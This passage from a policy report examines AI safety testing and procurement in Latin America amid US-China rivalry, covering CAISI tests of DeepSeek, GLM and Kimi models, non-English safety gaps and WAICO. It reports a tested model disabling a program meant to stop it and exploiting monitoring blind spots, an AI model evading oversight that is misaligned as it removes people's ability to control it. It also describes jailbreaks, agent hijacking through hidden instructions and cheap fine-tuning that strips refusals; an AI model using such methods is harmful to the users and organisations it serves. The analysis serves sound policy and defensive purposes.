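Older trade agreements limit AI rules too. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada bars governments from demanding a company's source code as a condition of selling its software, except for a specific investigation or inspection. Mexico could therefore examine the code of a hiring system after complaints, but could not require every American developer to hand over its code before selling software there. Most safety tests would still be possible because they only require asking a model questions and reading its answers.

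### American tests of Chinese models

Most of the detailed public tests of Chinese models come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the US Commerce Department's standards agency. CAISI tests for three weaknesses relevant here. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training. Agent hijacking happens when an AI agent follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email, website or file. Censorship is a refusal or a slanted answer on subjects that are sensitive for the Chinese government.

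In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. NIST announced that, with a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives similar ranges of 95 to 100% for DeepSeek and 5 to 12% for the American models. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow an attacker's hidden instructions. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*.

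CAISI ran DeepSeek's models on its own machines, without any filters that DeepSeek might add to its app. It could not do the same with GPT-5 or Opus 4, because their makers do not release the weights, so part of the gap might come from extra protection on the American companies' servers. That probably doesn't explain much of the gap, because the American group included gpt-oss, which anyone can download, and TechRepublic's top figure for American models is only 12%.

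CAISI has an interest in these results because it is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the programme to export American AI. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". To a Brazilian ministry, American models such as GPT-5 are also foreign. But CAISI appears to test honestly, because it also publishes findings that help Chinese companies.

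CAISI judged GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, to be probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, about level with an American model from six months earlier. It would help agents develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models did. But it seemed harder to hijack or jailbreak than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested. This matters in Latin America because Huawei sells GLM models there at a discount, and a bank could not reliably judge them by DeepSeek's 2025 test results.

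CAISI has tested other Chinese models since, mainly for their abilities. In April 2026, it estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In July, CAISI and its British counterpart ran a preliminary test in which CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 at exploiting software flaws. Criminals can download a cheap model that is good at hacking, so it is a problem for Latin American governments even if none of them buys it.

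A Chinese AI-safety group also tested DeepSeek's latest model in October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the group found better controls than in earlier versions, but the model could still turn off a program designed to stop it, exploit blind spots in monitoring and, on long tasks, obey deceptive instructions. These findings are useful support for the American concerns because the group had no obvious reason to make a Chinese company look bad.

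American safeguards also fail. Amazon's researchers got around those on Claude Fable 5 within days of its release in June 2026. The evidence supports a large difference in safeguards between DeepSeek and the best American models in 2025, and a smaller, less certain difference between newer models.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) went further than CAISI in a November report. It called the release of Chinese open-weight models a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent, compared it with Huawei's expansion, and warned that these models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss. This warning is plausible. The American security company CrowdStrike found in 2025 that a DeepSeek model wrote insecure code in 19% of cases, but in 27% when the prompt mentioned an industrial system in Tibet. Nobody has shown that DeepSeek intended this, and it could be a side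 effect of political training.

The comparison with Huawei is weaker for downloadable models such as Qwen, because they keep working without their developer. The committee recommends working with allies on rules for these models, so Latin American governments may soon receive the same request about Qwen that they received about Huawei's antennas.

### Tests in Spanish and Portuguese

A model can behave well in English and badly in another language, because developers do most of their safety training in English. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, was as heavily censored in Chinese as the most censored DeepSeek model, but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. A Colombian who asks it about Taiwan in Spanish may therefore get a franker answer than someone who asks in Chinese. This weakens the argument that Chinese models will spread Beijing's views in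 Latin America, though the finding covers only one model and the test did not include Portuguese.

There is much less evidence on how models handle dangerous requests. In 2025, government testing institutes from several countries compared how well models' safeguards worked in ten languages, including Malay, Farsi and Telugu but not Spanish or Portuguese. The safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English.

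Indigenous languages could be a bigger problem. In 2023, researchers at Brown University translated 520 harmful requests into other languages and sent them to GPT-4. It gave harmful answers to about 16% of the requests in Guarani, an official language of Paraguay, compared with 1% in English. GPT-4 is now very old, so the result is weak evidence about today's chatbots, but few testers outside the region are likely to check Guarani.

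In 2025, Melissa Robles and colleagues tested several models for bias in Spanish, using more than 4,000 prompts they had written, many of them based on Latin American sayings and stereotypes. They found that methods for reducing bias in English did not carry over well to Spanish. A buyer could use such prompts to test both American and Chinese models.

No Latin American government appears to have a testing institute like CAISI. The United States and its partners launched an international network of AI safety institutes in 2024 with members in Africa, Asia, Europe and North America, but none in Latin America. Chile's CENIA, which built Latam-GPT, and Brazil's National Laboratory for Scientific Computing have the most relevant skills and machines, but neither is responsible for approving models.

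Computing power is not the main obstacle to such tests. Trying 1,000 harmful requests in each of three languages (Spanish, Portuguese and English), with five jailbreaks per request, would produce 15,000 answers. If each answer were 1,000 tokens long, a server with eight Nvidia chips could generate them all in about 17 minutes at the speed DeepSeek reported in 2025. Even at $10 per million tokens, renting a model to generate those 15 million tokens would cost $150. Tests of agents take longer and cost more, but a small team could still afford them.

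It is harder to find people to write realistic requests and judge the answers, because they must know enough biology or computer security to tell a dangerous answer from a useless one. Access is another difficulty. A laboratory can download GLM and test it without asking anyone, but if it sends thousands of malicious requests to a developer's chatbot, the developer can close its account. CAISI has agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before release, and Brazil would have to negotiate its own.

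### Who controls an open-weight model's safeguards

CAISI measures refusals that developers train into the model's weights. These refusals are only the first layer of protection, and the company that deploys the model decides on most of the others.

| Safeguard | Closed model on the developer's servers | Open-weight model on a customer's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Developer | Developer at first, but the customer can remove them |
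| Filters on questions and answers | Developer, and the customer if it adds its own | Customer |
| Limits on what an agent may do | Mostly the customer | Customer |
| Monitoring for misuse | Developer and customer | Customer |
| Fixes for new jailbreaks | Developer installs them | Customer has to install them |

Anyone with a model's weights can train it a little further on examples of harmful answers until it stops refusing. In 2023 researchers removed most of the safeguards from one of OpenAI's models with ten such examples and less than 20 cents' worth of training. They used a customer service that OpenAI could change or close, but a developer can't stop people from training copies of a model they have already downloaded.

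A careful company can also make an open-weight model safer by adding a filter. If jailbreaks succeed 94% of the time without a filter, one that stops nine out of ten harmful answers would cut that to about 9.4%, close to the 8% that CAISI measured for American models. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the filter works equally well on all harmful answers, and an attacker can often disguise a request from both the model and the filter.

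Filters help less against hijacking. A clinic's agent that reads incoming email will eventually receive a message with hidden instructions. The clinic can protect itself better by requiring human approval before the agent sends patients' records outside the clinic or deletes anything. It should do this whether the agent runs on Claude or Qwen.

A rule based on the developer's nationality would miss much of the risk. A bank that uses GLM through Huawei depends on Huawei's filters, but it could also run the same weights itself with better filters or none. A regulator would have to test the finished service to find out how well it is filtered.

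### What governments ask for when they buy

A government can set conditions for its own purchases without waiting for an AI law. Brazil has had detailed rules for cloud services since 2021, and its rules for banks are the most demanding.

| Purchase | Audit | Incidents | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian bank renting cloud services | The central bank can see the contract, documentation and data | The bank must report serious ones to the central bank | The bank and central bank keep access, including to backups |
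| Brazilian federal agency renting cloud services | The provider must show security certificates | The provider must tell the agency | Restricted information must stay in Brazil |
| Any customer on Amazon's standard terms | Amazon supplies outside auditors' reports | Amazon reports data breaches without undue delay | The customer chooses the region |

The rules for banks apply to both Amazon and Huawei. Since banks are among Huawei's main cloud customers in the region, Brazil's central bank may already have more access to information about Huawei's service than many of the governments debating it.

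Brazil's rule for federal agencies is the kind of data localization that Rubio's cable opposes, but it does little harm to American companies because Amazon, Microsoft and Google all have cloud regions in Brazil. It is a much bigger problem for Huawei's cluster in Shantou, because an agency could not legally send restricted text there. The rules also forbid providers from using an agency's information to improve their AI without permission.

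All of these conditions were written for storage and ordinary software. Under them, an incident is a break-in, a leak or an interruption. A chatbot could tell a patient to take the wrong dose without any of these occurring, and the provider would then have no duty to report it. Brazil's AI bill would require companies to report serious harm from AI itself. Another bill, PL 846/2026, would set rules for AI governance in the public sector, according to Senado Notícias.

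Chile's purchasing agency, ChileCompra, worked with Adolfo Ibáñez University on standard tender documents for AI and data science projects. Agencies can use them to ask bidders how they will protect privacy, explain the system's results and check for discrimination. The documents would be more useful if they also let agencies test the model with their own questions and required suppliers to give notice before replacing it with a new version. Otherwise, a hospital that approved one version in March may unknowingly be using another by June.

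Costa Rica screened 5G suppliers by whether their home countries had joined the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which gave no information about the equipment. Audit rights take more work but give the buyer information about the product it is getting.

Whether a buyer can get such rights depends on its alternative suppliers. A ministry with offers from Microsoft, Huawei and Alibaba can ask all three for these rights and reject any that refuse. Costa Rica's state telecom company did not have that choice when it needed terminals for its fibre network.

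### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The Latin American signatories were Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Esther Dweck, Brazil's minister for public management, represented Brazil at the ceremony, as a photograph in Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) shows.

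Brazil and China are among the founding members of an international organisation for AI cooperation. It is meant to promote cooperation on AI and its global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) reports that it also plans joint research and aims to reduce inequalities between countries. The ministry's summary mentions no required test for models and no duty to report accidents. So far, Brazil has joined a forum for cooperation without taking on any known safety rule.

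Nine more countries had signed by mid-August, bringing the total to 38, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026). Seven of them, none Latin American, signed on July 31: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania (Fudan University, 2026).

As of August, WAICO had not settled its leadership or governance, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China became the first member to approve the agreement in November. Brazil's Congress normally has to approve treaties, so Brazil could still decide not to join.

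China's main principle is "digital sovereignty", which it set out in a paper for the UN in July. Under this principle, every state should be free to choose its own path in digital technology, and others should respect its choice. The idea appeals to governments that have just received an American warning about Huawei. It is less helpful for safety, because it gives no reason to criticise a government that chooses to have no rules, or one that uses AI to watch its opponents.

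Washington has tried to make countries choose. In August 2026 the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 governments that had signed its statement on AI opportunity, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*. The draft said that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and that members of Pax Silica could not also belong to conflicting initiatives. It did not name China. Reuters did not know when the department would send the letter or whether it would change the text first.

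The warning would mean little to Brazil, which had no Pax Silica membership to lose, but it matters more to Argentina and Costa Rica, which were members. Kazakhstan was the only country known to be in both groups, so the letter was probably meant to stop others from following it. Venezuela is an odd case because its government had been working with the Trump administration for six months when it signed China's agreement, and it later asked for access to ChatGPT.

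Latin American countries have also made commitments outside both camps. Ministers and senior officials from 17 Latin American and Caribbean countries signed a declaration on AI governance, cooperation and education in Cartagena in August 2024, according to the OECD's *Cartagena de Indias Declaration for Governance* (2026). The declaration is not legally binding, but the Council of Europe's AI convention, which Uruguay has signed, will bind countries that ratify it. In 2023 Brazil and Chile joined the United States and China in the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that the most advanced models could cause serious harm. Agreement between the two powers has since become harder. When Trump and Xi met in late September 2026, they ruled out regulating AI, according to Senado Notícias.

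### Lower standards or more bargaining power

Some people fear that the rivalry will lower safety standards, because countries that want investment or cheap AI will avoid upsetting their suppliers. Washington pushes in that direction by opposing strict data rules, and its AI opportunity statement puts growth ahead of heavy regulation. At a UN meeting in July, neither country offered safer AI in return for business. American officials argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China promoted its cheap open models as a public good, The Next Web reported.

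But it is hard to find a Latin American safety law that foreign pressure has clearly weakened. Argentina's promise on data is the best example, and as of early December it still needed congressional approval. Peru put its AI rules into force. Brazil's bill has been pending for two years for reasons that would mostly exist without China, such as elections, copyright and disagreements between the two houses. The pressure may work earlier, by discouraging ministers from proposing a rule at all, which would leave little evidence.

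Supporters of digital non-alignment expect the opposite, because competing suppliers have to offer more. LatinAmerican Post adds that the region could specialise in trustworthy AI, such as credit scoring that customers can appeal against. The logic is sound, but so far buyers seem to have used their bargaining power mainly to get lower prices. Huawei promised Panama a transparency centre, which would have been a real safety concession, but had not built it by mid-2025.

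Brazil's rules for banks are better evidence of what buyers can achieve, and the rivalry had little to do with them. Cloud companies accept the rules because they want Brazilian banks as customers. A large market with one clear rule can get suppliers to accept it even if they are all American. Honduras or Paraguay would find this much harder alone, but a second supplier or a joint purchase with other countries could give them enough bargaining power.

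The rivalry already gives the region free information about the faults of Chinese models, because the US government has a strong motive to find them and publishes what it finds. Nobody with CAISI's resources has the same motive to publish the faults of American models in Spanish or Portuguese. A team of ten testers to do this might cost $1 million a year, or less than $60,000 for each of the 17 countries that signed the Cartagena declaration. Several of those countries have already worked together on Latam-GPT, with a budget of about $500,000.
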